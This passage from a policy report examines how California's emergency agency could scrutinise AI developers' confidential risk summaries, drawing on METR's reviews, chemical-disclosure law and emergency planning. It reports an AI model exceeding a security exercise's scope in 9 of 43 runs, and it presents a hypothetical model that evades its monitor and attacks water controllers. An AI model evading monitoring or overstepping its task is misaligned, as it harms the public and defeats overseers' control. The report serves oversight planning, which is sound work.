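Each summary would take 28 hours: one for the log, four for the comparison with last quarter, ten for the public documents and other developers, five for writing questions and eight for follow-up. Twenty-four summaries would take 672 hours a year, well within the moderate estimate. Under the heavy load, 48 summaries would need 1,344 hours but the staff would have only 875, so they would have to give quiet filings a shorter reading.

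AI tools could do some of this work, since they are good at marking changes and drafting questions. But if an official pastes a confidential summary into a commercial chatbot, the text goes to an AI company, quite possibly a competitor of the one that wrote it. Using a model that runs on the state's own computers avoids that. It is also awkward to have a company's model judge the company's own filing, and officials should not count such a review as an outside opinion. Anthropic has already published a review of this kind in its August report, which includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

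### What a generalist can and cannot catch

Staff can find some errors with arithmetic alone. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research, which relied partly on a survey of how people used Anthropic's model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anyone with the survey responses could have found the miscount, but Cal OES would see only the total, so it should ask how many people a survey went to and how many answered each question.

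METR's review of the same section is less encouraging for a reader who has only a summary. METR did not think Anthropic's report supported its conclusion about the risk, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because it had since found in its own tests that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. A generalist who sees a weak argument can't tell whether the company's conclusion is wrong or is right for other reasons.

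An honest company can also be mistaken. Anthropic reported three incidents to Representative Casar, but its search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of runs in which models also had internet access. Anthropic came across those runs in August while preparing material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and no other case of similar or greater severity turned up.

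Someone reading a summary that listed three incidents could not have known about the fourth. It was discovered because an outsider asked for the underlying records and Anthropic had to gather them. Cal OES has no express power to demand records, but it can ask how a company searched and what the search left out. An answer such as "We searched the runs that we believed had internet access" is more useful than "We found three incidents" because it shows where a fourth might be.

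A little arithmetic shows how much reassurance a clean reading should give. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 percent of summaries contain a seriously false statement. Suppose also that a careful generalist becomes suspicious of 30 percent of the false summaries and, by mistake, of 5 percent of the true ones. The chance that a summary is false even though it raised no suspicion is

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 3.7%

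The reader started at 5 percent and has got to 3.7, which is hardly worth mentioning to a superior. A suspicious summary is another matter. The chance that it is false is

(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 24%

With 24 summaries a year, the reader would suspect one about three times every two years and be right roughly one time in four. Following up on each suspicion would take a letter and a few phone calls. At these rates, the agency would catch one false summary about every three years and miss more than twice as many. That seems worth the effort, provided that nobody at Cal OES treats the summaries that raised no suspicion as verified.

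### What METR found in Anthropic's August report

METR's recent work shows how much better experts do when a company gives them more to read. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, which included material missing from the public version, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions after its comments.

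Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The withheld material mattered particularly for one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring of its models. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the researchers to think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall rating stayed the same, so an official who compared only the two ratings would have missed this concern.

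An emergency planner can also use the reason for a rating to judge how long it will last. A risk that is low because safeguards work may stay low when a stronger model arrives, but a rating that is low because the model isn't capable enough lasts only until a model is, and Anthropic and its competitors are all trying to build more capable models. Even without understanding the tests, Cal OES staff could ask every developer which of these reasons its rating rests on and which new ability would make the company change it.

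METR then examined a different chapter, on automated research, much more closely, using a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning. A state agency would want to know that sooner than almost anything else in the report, because the warning is useful only if it arrives in time to act on.

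In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which limits what the public can check. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is believable, and it would apply equally to a summary sent to the state. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together, so even full access did not produce a clear answer.

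Under METR's terms, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Cal OES could ask each developer to end its summary with a similar statement saying whether it left out anything that mattered to its conclusion and, if so, what kind of information it was. A statement such as "We have omitted the test results on which this rating mainly rests" would give an official plenty to ask about without revealing the results.

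The governor proposed two positions for Cal OES to cover all the companies, while METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving the six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

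*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that people are talking about verifying and auditing AI companies before the science is ready. According to the paper, companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on a safety test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. This is a serious objection to expecting an audit to settle whether a model is safe. It applies much less to checking whether a monitor runs every six hours or whether a company has ever tested its shutdown, which are the facts an emergency agency can use.

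### The ban on false statements

SB 53 gives the questions some legal force by banning developers from making materially false or misleading statements to the state about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published framework.

The penalty rises with the severity of the violation, but for any company big enough to count as a large developer, even the $1 million maximum is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. A public lawsuit over lying to an emergency agency would probably worry the company more than the fine.

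Cal OES should put precise questions in writing and ask for written answers, because precise statements are the easiest to prove false. As worded, SB 53's ban on false statements covers these answers as well as the summary. If an official asks "What share of your internal agents does the monitor cover?", the company will either give a number it must be able to defend or give no number, and either response is worth recording. Informal phone calls also have a place, since they may bring franker answers, but they leave no text to compare with the facts later.

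Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose a developer had a gap like the one The Next Web reported in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, but mistakenly believed its filters covered all traffic and told Cal OES so. Whether the good-faith exception applied would depend on whether it was reasonable to make that claim for most of a year without checking. The company would find it harder to argue that this was reasonable if Cal OES had asked in writing when it last checked.

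Someone also has to discover the false statement. Cal OES sees only the summary and cannot inspect the company, so proof would usually have to come from an employee, an outside evaluator or the aftermath of an incident. The eight positions proposed for the Attorney General would help bring a case, but the people in them would not find one in a summary that nobody at Cal OES had questioned.

### Where outside expertise could come from

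Two California laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, may eventually give Cal OES people to consult. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which would assess AI systems for safety and risk. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called it the first of its kind in the nation. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

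SB 813 changed in the Legislature. For a July 1 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed its subject as a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The signed version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is titled "Independent verification organizations".

Most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on these two, but a framework won't immediately produce a list of qualified firms, so Cal OES may not have one for much of 2027. California also doesn't yet require developers to have an outsider verify their summaries. The November recommendations would make independent testing mandatory, if the Legislature agrees.

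The main worry about verifiers is who pays them. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who writes a harsh report risks losing the client, and a firm known for harsh reports may not get new ones. Independence standards can reduce that pressure but can't remove it while the company under review is paying.

Cal OES could avoid the problem by choosing experts from the registry and paying them itself. If an expert spent 20 hours on each of 24 summaries a year, at an assumed $250 an hour, the work would cost $120,000, about a fifth of the $618,000 in the governor's request. The agency could also keep its staff at two and buy a biologist's time in one quarter and a security engineer's in the next. That suits the work better than hiring one specialist, because the summaries may not stay on one subject. Cal OES would first have to settle whether an outside consultant may see a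 summary.

METR has the most relevant experience, and it has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. But companies must agree to the terms of its access. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and it redacted much of the evidence behind the November assessment. An evaluator that needs access again next year has some reason to soften its criticism, though METR's record so far does not suggest that it has. Cal OES should read METR's reviews closely, because they are free and each covers a document similar to the ones the agency receives, but it should not expect METR to disclose what Anthropic has redacted.

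Government institutes can test the models, which someone who only reads documents cannot do. In a security exercise, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connection on, as was its normal practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute reported this itself on August 4, and it no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

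That is the kind of evidence Cal OES needs, gathered by people who don't work for the developer. It is also evidence that testing has dangers of its own. The institute answers to the British government and has no obligation to California. Sharing unpublished results with a state agency might put its access to the companies at risk, so in practice Cal OES would be relying on what the institute publishes. The federal testing center in the Commerce Department would be the natural domestic partner, but the governor's November announcement accused Washington of a "reckless failure" to oversee AI, which makes it harder to ask for help.

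Universities have fewer commercial ties than auditing firms, and the state already draws on them. Newsom's advisers on the November recommendations included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Rob Reich of Stanford. But AI companies also want to hire the people who understand frontier AI well enough to help. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, Chen has already gone to Cal OES, one writer is now at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI. None of them has done anything wrong, but an academic who reads a developer's confidential summary in spring and joins a rival in autumn takes that knowledge along. Cal OES would therefore want its contracts to require a declaration of interests and a waiting period.

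The best expert for many of the agency's questions may work outside AI. A security researcher can assess whether Model R can take over a pump controller, but an engineer who has run a water system should assess whether a town would then run out of water, and after how many hours. Cal OES already works with such engineers. The agency can ask one about the water supply without naming the company, the model or the summary that prompted the question.

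## Keeping the summaries confidential and still using them

If Cal OES asks an engineer about pumps because of a confidential summary, the question reveals some of what the summary contains, even if the agency names nobody. Most uses of a summary leak some information this way, because preparing for an emergency means telling other people what to prepare for. SB 53 gives Cal OES strict instructions for guarding the summaries but almost none for sharing their contents.

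### What the exemption covers

The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask a state agency for its records. SB 53 exempts three kinds of documents from it: critical safety incident reports, reports from employees under the whistleblower rules, and reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A journalist who asks Cal OES for a summary can therefore expect a refusal. The exemption alone would still let the agency release a summary by choice, but SB 53's need-to-know rule prevents that.

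Cal OES will also hold documents that the exemption does not name, such as a developer's letter setting its filing schedule, the developer's answers to follow-up questions, the analysts' notes and any warning the agency sends to a utility. A requester could argue that none of these is a report of an assessment. Other exemptions in the Public Records Act may protect some of them, but Cal OES would have to justify withholding each document. It can reduce the problem by asking developers to send their answers as written updates to the summary, which SB 53 already mentions.

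### Who else may see a summary

A clause in SB 53 lets Cal OES and the Attorney General share incident reports and employee reports, but it does not cover internal-use summaries. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The clause names only state and federal recipients, so on a strict reading a county emergency manager could not receive even an incident report.

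A developer's lawyer would say the omission of summaries was deliberate, but a lawyer for Cal OES would have some good replies. Only the Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to transmit "a compliant document", and judging whether a summary complies requires reading it, so the act must allow at least one reader outside Cal OES. The need-to-know rule also covers "any reports related to internal use", which is broad enough to include an incident report about a model used inside the company. Since the act expressly lets Cal OES send incident reports to the Legislature, the rule can't require such documents to always stay within the agency.

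The Legislature also had to give a reason for the secrecy, because California's constitution requires one when a law limits public access to records. It said the information could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident "if disclosed to the public." The response may depend on sharing the information with a water utility's emergency manager, which is not disclosure to the public.

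These arguments might not persuade a cautious official, but Cal OES has two safer options. A developer may share its own summary with anyone, so Cal OES can ask for written permission to pass on all or part of it. The agency can also pass on advice without the document, for example by asking a utility to check that it can run its pumps by hand.

### The arguments over secrecy

Developers and business groups argue that disclosing the summaries could reveal trade secrets to rivals or help attackers, and that companies may write less frankly for a wider audience. The California Chamber of Commerce warned about attackers during the debate on the bill. The conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) made a similar security argument about chemical plants. It called EPA's goal of transparency laudable to some extent but warned that too much of it "can undermine our country's security".

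The Legislature made a case against secrecy in SB 53 itself. It declared in the opening findings that public trust would benefit from access to information as companies study the effects of their own technology, and that transparency advances accountability and competition. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly argued that AI tools with private code and parameters escape collective oversight because independent experts cannot examine how they work.

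In *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, Chernila and Pacenza (2026) discuss EPA's plan to collect and publish less about chemical plants. Writing on behalf of the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of academics and nonprofit staff, they argue that if the government gathers less data because it lacks proof that a safeguard works, it will have even less proof the next time it considers the question. The same could happen in California. If nobody outside Cal OES ever sees a summary, nobody can show that the summaries are poor, and the Legislature will have little reason to require better ones.

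Each side is right about some of the information in a summary. Publishing how Corvane's Model R evaded its monitor would help an attacker, but publishing that Corvane can stop the model in 30 minutes would not, and it would let other companies, researchers and customers ask whether that is fast enough. Cal OES therefore needs a way to separate the two kinds of information, which chemical regulators have been trying to do since 1999.

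### Worst-case scenarios in reading rooms

Congress's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) restricted access to the worst-case scenarios in risk management plans while the government studied the danger of posting them on the internet and the benefits of public access. EPA (2000), in a fact sheet issued with the Justice Department, reported the government's findings that public access would give companies a reason to reduce the risk of accidents, but that an online database would increase the risk that someone caused a release on purpose.

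The resulting rule, which is still in force, lets anyone read the scenarios on paper in a federal reading room. Visitors show photo identification and sign a statement that they have seen scenarios for no more than ten plants that month. They can take handwritten notes but can't copy or remove anything. The limit does not apply to plants that could affect the district where the visitor lives or works, if the visitor brings proof of address.

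At ten plants a month, one person would need about 96 years to write down the scenarios for all 11,510 sites registered in 2023. The rule therefore keeps a would-be attacker from listing the most dangerous plants in the country but lets a resident learn about every plant nearby. The law protects the compilation much more strictly than the facts in it. EPA's FAQ page on the law lists what it restricted: the scenario sections of the plans, the database built from them, and any state or national ranking of named plants. A fire chief may tell a town meeting how far a plant's gas cloud could travel but may not hand out the scenario sections. Companies may also publish their own scenarios.

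EPA added an online lookup, the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, that tells people whether an address might fall inside any plant's danger zone. It doesn't name the plant but directs them to agencies that can. EPA's study of the benefits had found that people respond far more to interpreted information than to raw data, and the lookup gives them a usable answer without releasing the scenario behind it.

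In its February 2026 proposal, EPA acknowledged that the reading rooms are few, even in large states, and generally far from the communities at risk. According to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, California has rooms in San Francisco, Sacramento, Los Angeles and San Diego, while thirteen states, including Oregon and Virginia, have none. Many rooms require an appointment several days ahead so that staff can print the pages.

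### The online tool that EPA removed

The 1999 restrictions never applied to the rest of a risk management plan, including the accident history and emergency contacts, but EPA has repeatedly changed its mind about how to release that information. A 2017 rule required companies to give certain information within 45 days to anyone who asked. EPA rescinded that in 2019, arguing that it had "underweighted security concerns". In 2024 it restored the requirement, but only for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant, a distance that covers 90 percent of worst-case toxic releases.

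EPA also launched a searchable public website, the RMP Public Data Tool, on March 1, 2024. It took the tool down in April 2025, late on a Friday according to The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark*. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) argued that restoring access would save lives. The February 2026 proposal would bring the tool back without its map and let people search only by county or plant name. It would also end the requirement that companies answer requests themselves. EPA also asked for comments on keeping the tool offline permanently. In July 2026, EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still described the tool as offline while the agency reviewed comments.

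The evidence for the security concern is thin. EPA wrote in its proposal that it knew of no new data linking the publication of this information to crime. It cited a 2021 study that documented 84 deliberate attacks on chemical and petrochemical plants but found no terrorist attack on such plants in North America since the 1970s. Chernila and Pacenza add that the Justice Department's assessment, on which EPA still relies, dates from 2000, when both terrorism and the internet were very different. These are good arguments for restoring the tool, but they don't show that posting the worst-case scenarios would be safe, because the scenarios have been hard to obtain for most of that time and nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

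Chernila and Pacenza also cite an explosion at the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026, when the tool had been offline for almost a year. They argue that neighbors and first responders had lost access to the refinery's plan. The argument is stronger for the neighbors, because local officials can obtain plans through their own channels. Neighbors could have read the plan in the federal reading room in nearby Beaumont, but they would have had to think of going there before the explosion.

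The data stayed public after the tool was removed. Campaigners have since published an online map showing how close the sites are to schools and hospitals, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. The information is now on a website that EPA neither checks nor corrects.

### Texas after the West explosion

Texas had a similar dispute over Tier II forms. After the West explosion, reporters and residents wanted to know which other sites stored ammonium nitrate. The state health department had released such data before, but in 2014 Greg Abbott, then the state's attorney general, ruled that a state homeland security law made it confidential. Abbott told reporters that people could ask the companies themselves.

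The security concern had some basis, since ammonium nitrate was the main ingredient of the truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. But the ruling did not make the information secret. Under EPCRA, as EPA notes in its February proposal, a person can still ask the local emergency planning committee for a particular site's inventory. That works only where a committee is active. In a 2023 survey that EPA cites, states counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status.

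The ruling mainly prevented outsiders from surveying the whole state. A parent could still find out about the local fertilizer store with some effort, but a newspaper could no longer easily list every store in Texas with wooden bins near a school. The officials who had the full data missed things, as the McLennan County committee had when it left West Fertilizer out of its plan, but they could still use the data privately. The State Fire Marshal's Office held its public meetings on ammonium nitrate, including the one in Athens, without publishing a statewide list of sites.

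The chemical rules limit visitors to ten plants a month, which protects a database of thousands. The same kind of limit would do almost nothing to protect AI summaries, because there are so few that a visitor could read every California summary in an afternoon. Cal OES therefore has to control which sentences leave the building.

### What publication adds to a filing

Confidentiality also has a less obvious drawback, since companies may behave better when they know the public will read what they file. The Toxics Release Inventory, another product of EPCRA, is the best-known example. Since the late 1980s, plants have reported each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and EPA publishes the figures by site. The economist James Hamilton found that companies listed in the first published figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came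 out. Reported releases of the chemicals covered from the start fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

That decline is weak evidence by itself, because the plants estimate their own releases, other pollution laws tightened in the same years, and there was no comparison group of similar plants that filed privately.

Drinking water provides a better test. In 1996 Congress required local water systems to report water quality and any violations of health standards to their customers each year. Systems with up to 500 customers only had to make the report available on request, those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and larger ones had to mail it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that the mailing requirement cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent. According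 to the Transparency Policy Project, the study also found that severe health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, then repeated the test nationally with more than 46,000 water systems. They matched systems that had to publish with smaller ones that did not, and compared how their violations changed after reporting began in 1998. Publication prevented about 39 health violations a year for every 1,000 systems, a 33 percent reduction, and the effect lasted for at least the four years they studied. Requiring systems to mail the report had no clear additional effect.

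These systems had already been reporting their violations to the government for years, and they improved when customers could read about the violations too. An internal-use summary under SB 53 that only Cal OES reads resembles the earlier reports, so California should not expect the summaries to produce the gains that these studies measured.

Baker and colleagues, however, do not think public pressure was the most likely cause. The effect was much the same in rich and poor counties and in Democratic and Republican ones, which they would not expect if angry customers were driving it. They suspect that water systems learned and improved by preparing the reports. If so, a confidential summary could have a similar effect inside an AI company, provided that writing it takes real work. But the paper is inconsistent about the comparison group, the smallest systems. It describes them in one place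 as having to keep a report available and in another as not having to produce one. If they did have to write reports, writing alone can't explain the difference between the groups, and publication probably mattered.

Publication can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Baker and colleagues note earlier research in which water systems timed or chose their samples to avoid detecting a violation. An AI developer could avoid finding problems more easily, because SB 53 requires it to summarize only the assessments it has made. Full publication might therefore lead developers to run fewer tests and report fewer problems. But the finding about mailing suggests that a modest form of publication achieved most of the benefit, so publishing a few lines a year might be worthwhile even if the summaries themselves stay confidential.

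### Who should see what

Cal OES could divide the readers into five groups and give each one only what it needs to act. The table shows how this would work for each group, using the summary from Corvane, the invented developer.

| Reader | What the reader gets | Corvane's Model R, as this reader sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Corvane's safety staff | The full assessment and test logs | How the model broke into each simulated controller and how it got past the monitor |
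| Cal OES analysts and named staff at the cybersecurity center | The whole summary | The model took over pump controllers in 7 of 20 attempts and evaded the monitor twice. The monitor reads logs every six hours. The duty officer's number is 555-0142. |
| Named engineers and emergency managers at water utilities that use the controller | A warning without the company, the model or the test scores | "An automated attack could take over this type of pump controller within about four hours. Check this month that your crew can run the pumps by hand. If settings change without explanation, call the state duty line." |
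| The governor and a few legislators | A spoken briefing, with no copies | "One developer has an unreleased model that can attack water utilities in tests, and its monitoring has a gap. The state has no power to make the company close it." |
| The public | A few lines in a yearly report | "Cal OES asked water utilities to practice running their pumps by hand, partly because of what AI developers had reported." |

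The analysts get no description of how the model evaded the monitor. They couldn't use it, and it would be the part of the file most valuable to a thief. If the cybersecurity center needs the method, one person there can ask Corvane for it and read it at the company's office.

From the warning, a utility engineer would know what might happen and how to prepare, but not where the danger came from. This is almost the reverse of a Tier II form. The firefighters in West had the name of the chemical, but nobody had told them what it could do. The engineer calls the state duty line instead of Corvane's duty officer because Corvane's phone number would identify the company.

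People tend to ignore anonymous warnings, so this one should include how the state learned of the risk. "This comes from a company's own tests on simulated equipment, and we know of no real attack" would help an engineer decide how much overtime to spend on it. If the warning leaked, attackers would learn that the controller had a weakness, so before sending it Cal OES should ask Corvane whether it has told the manufacturer. The manufacturer needs the technical details more than any utility does and may be able to fix the flaw.

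SB 53 doesn't create a security clearance for local officials, so Cal OES could keep a list of one or two people at each large utility who have signed a short agreement about handling warnings. Cal OES should still write each warning assuming it may become public, because the exemption may not cover it and local utilities also have to answer records requests.

A version of EPA's address lookup could let an engineer at a registered utility enter the controller models the utility uses and learn whether the state has advice about them, without seeing a filing or waiting for an analyst to remember that utility. Cal OES would have to restrict the lookup to registered utilities and limit the number of searches, or an attacker could enter one model after another and find out which were vulnerable.

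Briefing legislators on a summary's contents is the most legally doubtful use, because the act's sharing clause leaves summaries out. The simplest solution is to have the developer write the shareable version. Cal OES could ask every company to end its summary with one paragraph that the agency may show to other officials and another that it may publish. Corvane's lawyers would remove anything they consider a trade secret, so the agency would not have to guess what to withhold. If the paragraph for officials omitted the gap in monitoring, Cal OES could ask Corvane for permission to add it.

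When developers redact documents that they publish under SB 53, they must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as they safely can, and keep the original text for five years. These rules do not cover the confidential summaries, but Cal OES could ask developers to do the same for them and for the two shareable paragraphs.

### The annual report

Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized report on incidents every year "beginning January 1, 2027", so the first report could arguably arrive at any time that year. The Department of Technology, by contrast, must send its recommendations on the act's definitions "on or before" that date. The public should be able to get a copy of the Cal OES report, because the act's list of records exempt from disclosure does not include it.

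The report may contain very little, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If it does contain something, hiding the developer's identity will be difficult. Suppose each detail in an account rules out half of the remaining companies. Three details would then identify one of six developers, and four would identify one of twelve. Identifying one of the 11,510 chemical sites would take fourteen.

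An account might read: "In the spring, an unreleased model deceived its developer's monitoring while writing code." A reader who follows the industry may know which companies had an unreleased model in the spring and which of those let it write most of their code, and perhaps only one company fits. Totals can also identify a company. If the report counts five incidents of some kind and one developer has already published four of its own, readers can infer that the fifth probably happened at another developer. If the report says that two developers had such an incident, each of them learns that exactly one rival did.

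Statistical agencies often withhold any figure that is based on only a few companies. If Cal OES required at least five companies per figure and only six developers filed, it could publish totals for all six but could not break them down, because readers could subtract a figure for five companies from the total to get the sixth company's figure. It could also combine several years of filings, or ask a developer for permission to name it. A company that has already disclosed an incident on its own website has little reason to refuse.

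The Attorney General has a harder version of the same problem. The office must publish its own yearly report, also starting in 2027, on what employees have disclosed under the whistleblower rules. The law protects only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, which may be a small team in some companies. A detail that identifies the company could let colleagues guess who made the disclosure. This is presumably why the Legislature barred the Attorney General from including anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

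Cal OES does not have to include the internal-use summaries in its annual report, but the act does not forbid a short chapter on how it handled them. Without disclosing anything about a model, the chapter could report how many summaries arrived, how many were late, how many questions the agency sent, how many the developers answered and how many warnings went out as a result.

Confidential summaries could still put some pressure on the companies. If the report stated that three of six developers had left questions unanswered, the other three would have a reason to announce that they had answered theirs. Reporters would then question the companies that had stayed silent.

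## Turning a summary into a response plan

A water utility can act on a warning from the state only if its staff, the county and Cal OES already know what each of them will do next. Emergency agencies settle this by writing plans and rehearsing them, as Cal OES routinely does for floods and earthquakes. At this stage, the generalist agency therefore has much more expertise than the AI developer.

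### The planning cycle

Planners start by listing what could go wrong, where, and who would be hurt. They turn the most important of these hazards into planning scenarios, which are emergencies described with a definite size and effects, such as a flood that closes two highways and forces 40,000 people out of their homes for a week. Each effect creates tasks, and the planners assign every task to a named post with a deadline. They then look for gaps by comparing the tasks with the people, vehicles and phone numbers that actually exist. An exercise usually reveals more gaps. The planners then revise the plan and repeat the process.

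California has four large plans of this kind, three for earthquakes and one for floods in the north. According to the Assembly Committee on Emergency Management's *AB 2472* (2026), an analysis of a bill to add more, Cal OES trains and holds exercises on the plans' scenarios and updates the plans every five years with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). State law gives Cal OES 180 days after each declared disaster to complete a report on the response.

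A mistake in the first step affects all the others, as it did in McLennan County, where each year officials reviewed a chemical plan that left out West Fertilizer. The table applies the cycle to three of the harms listed in SB 53.

| Step | Chemical or biological attack | Cyberattack on infrastructure | Model outside its developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | What kind of agent a model could help someone make, and whether a treatment exists | Which equipment a model could attack, and who uses it | What the model could reach, such as rented servers or other companies' machines |
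| Write a scenario | Sixty people arrive at four hospitals with the same severe symptoms | Pumps stop at three water utilities before dawn | Copies of a model keep attacking from rented servers after the developer shuts down its own |
| Assign tasks | Doctors report the cluster, a state laboratory identifies the agent, police open an investigation | Operators run the pumps by hand, counties deliver drinking water | The developer stops its copies, the server companies stop the rest, victims disconnect |
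| Find gaps | Too little antidote, no laboratory staff on a Sunday | Too few operators who have ever run the pumps by hand | Nobody at the state knows which server company to call |
| Exercise | Hospitals, laboratories and police | Utilities, counties and the state cybersecurity center | A developer, a server company and the cybersecurity center |
| Revise | When stocks or treatments change | When utilities replace equipment | When a developer starts using a stronger model |

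Sixty patients is just above SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, so this is close to the smallest attack that would count as catastrophic under the law. Chemical and biological attacks need separate scenarios. A chemical release usually makes people ill within minutes or hours, and firefighters are the first to arrive. An infection can spread for days before a doctor notices that several patients have the same unusual disease.

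Planners normally rank hazards partly by likelihood, which is hard for AI. The committee's analysis cites a 72 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area before 2044. Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI agent attacking a water system, and Corvane's tests on simulated controllers do not provide one.

Cal OES could instead favor scenarios whose tasks would also help in other disasters. A county that learns to run its pumps by hand in case of a cyberattack can do the same after an earthquake, so the training is useful even if no AI-driven attack happens. Choosing every scenario this way would neglect stranger cases, such as a model running on rented servers, so perhaps one exercise in three should have little in common with any natural disaster.

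### Effects that existing plans cover

California's *State Emergency Plan* (Cal OES, 2024) describes 15 hazards, including earthquakes, wildfires, volcanoes, pandemics, hazardous materials, energy disruption, cyberattacks and terrorist attacks. AI is not on the list, and there is a good case for leaving it off. An operator whose pumps stop won't know why, and most of the instructions they need will be the same whether the cause is a storm, a criminal or an AI agent.

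California already plans for power cuts this way. A Cal OES toolkit helps local governments protect public health during power cuts "regardless of the cause". The state's utilities also cut power deliberately when strong winds might bring down lines and start fires. They must notify customers first and consider people who rely on powered medical equipment or refrigerated medicine. After a cyberattack on the grid, the same people would need help just as urgently, but they would have no advance notice.

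AI agents might attack water systems in much the same ways that people already do. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026), federal officials recently warned of a suspected Iran-linked cyber operation against more than 30 utilities in Minnesota. If an AI agent had been responsible, operators would still have had to regain control of their equipment and keep the water safe to drink.

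Hospitals are less well prepared. COVID-19 gave California recent experience of a surge in patients, but the Assembly committee's analysis lists shortages of protective equipment, poor access to tests, and problems with hospital capacity and data sharing. In 2008, Cal OES and its federal partners recommended large-scale plans for pandemics and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive attacks. As of March 2026, the state had neither. AB 2472 would require both, plus a plan for wildfires near towns, but Cal OES would still need time to write them. A narrower 2025 bill from the same committee, which called for a wildfire plan and recovery plans, stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The state is therefore least prepared for the first harm on SB 53's list, a weapon made with a model's help.

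Some assumptions in existing plans could also fail in an AI attack. Under mutual aid, counties lend one another crews and equipment. This works after an earthquake in San Francisco because Fresno's water crews are free to help. If both cities use the same pump controller, one attack could stop the pumps in both, and Fresno's crews would be needed in Fresno. An attacker can also stop a pump again an hour after a crew restarts it.

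Most plans also assume that people can call 911. Cal OES is replacing the current system, which relies on 1980s technology, with an internet-based one it expects to finish in 2030. In March, staff of the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee reported that 23 of the state's roughly 450 dispatch centers would temporarily use one vendor for both their main and backup systems. They warned that an outage at that vendor could be a problem and urged the Legislature to consider whether the new system was ready for cyber threats. At least one AI exercise should therefore include a period when 911 doesn't work.

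### What a response to an AI attack would also need

A utility operator or fire chief following an existing plan would have no reason to call an AI developer. That leaves the state without four things it would need if a model were involved.

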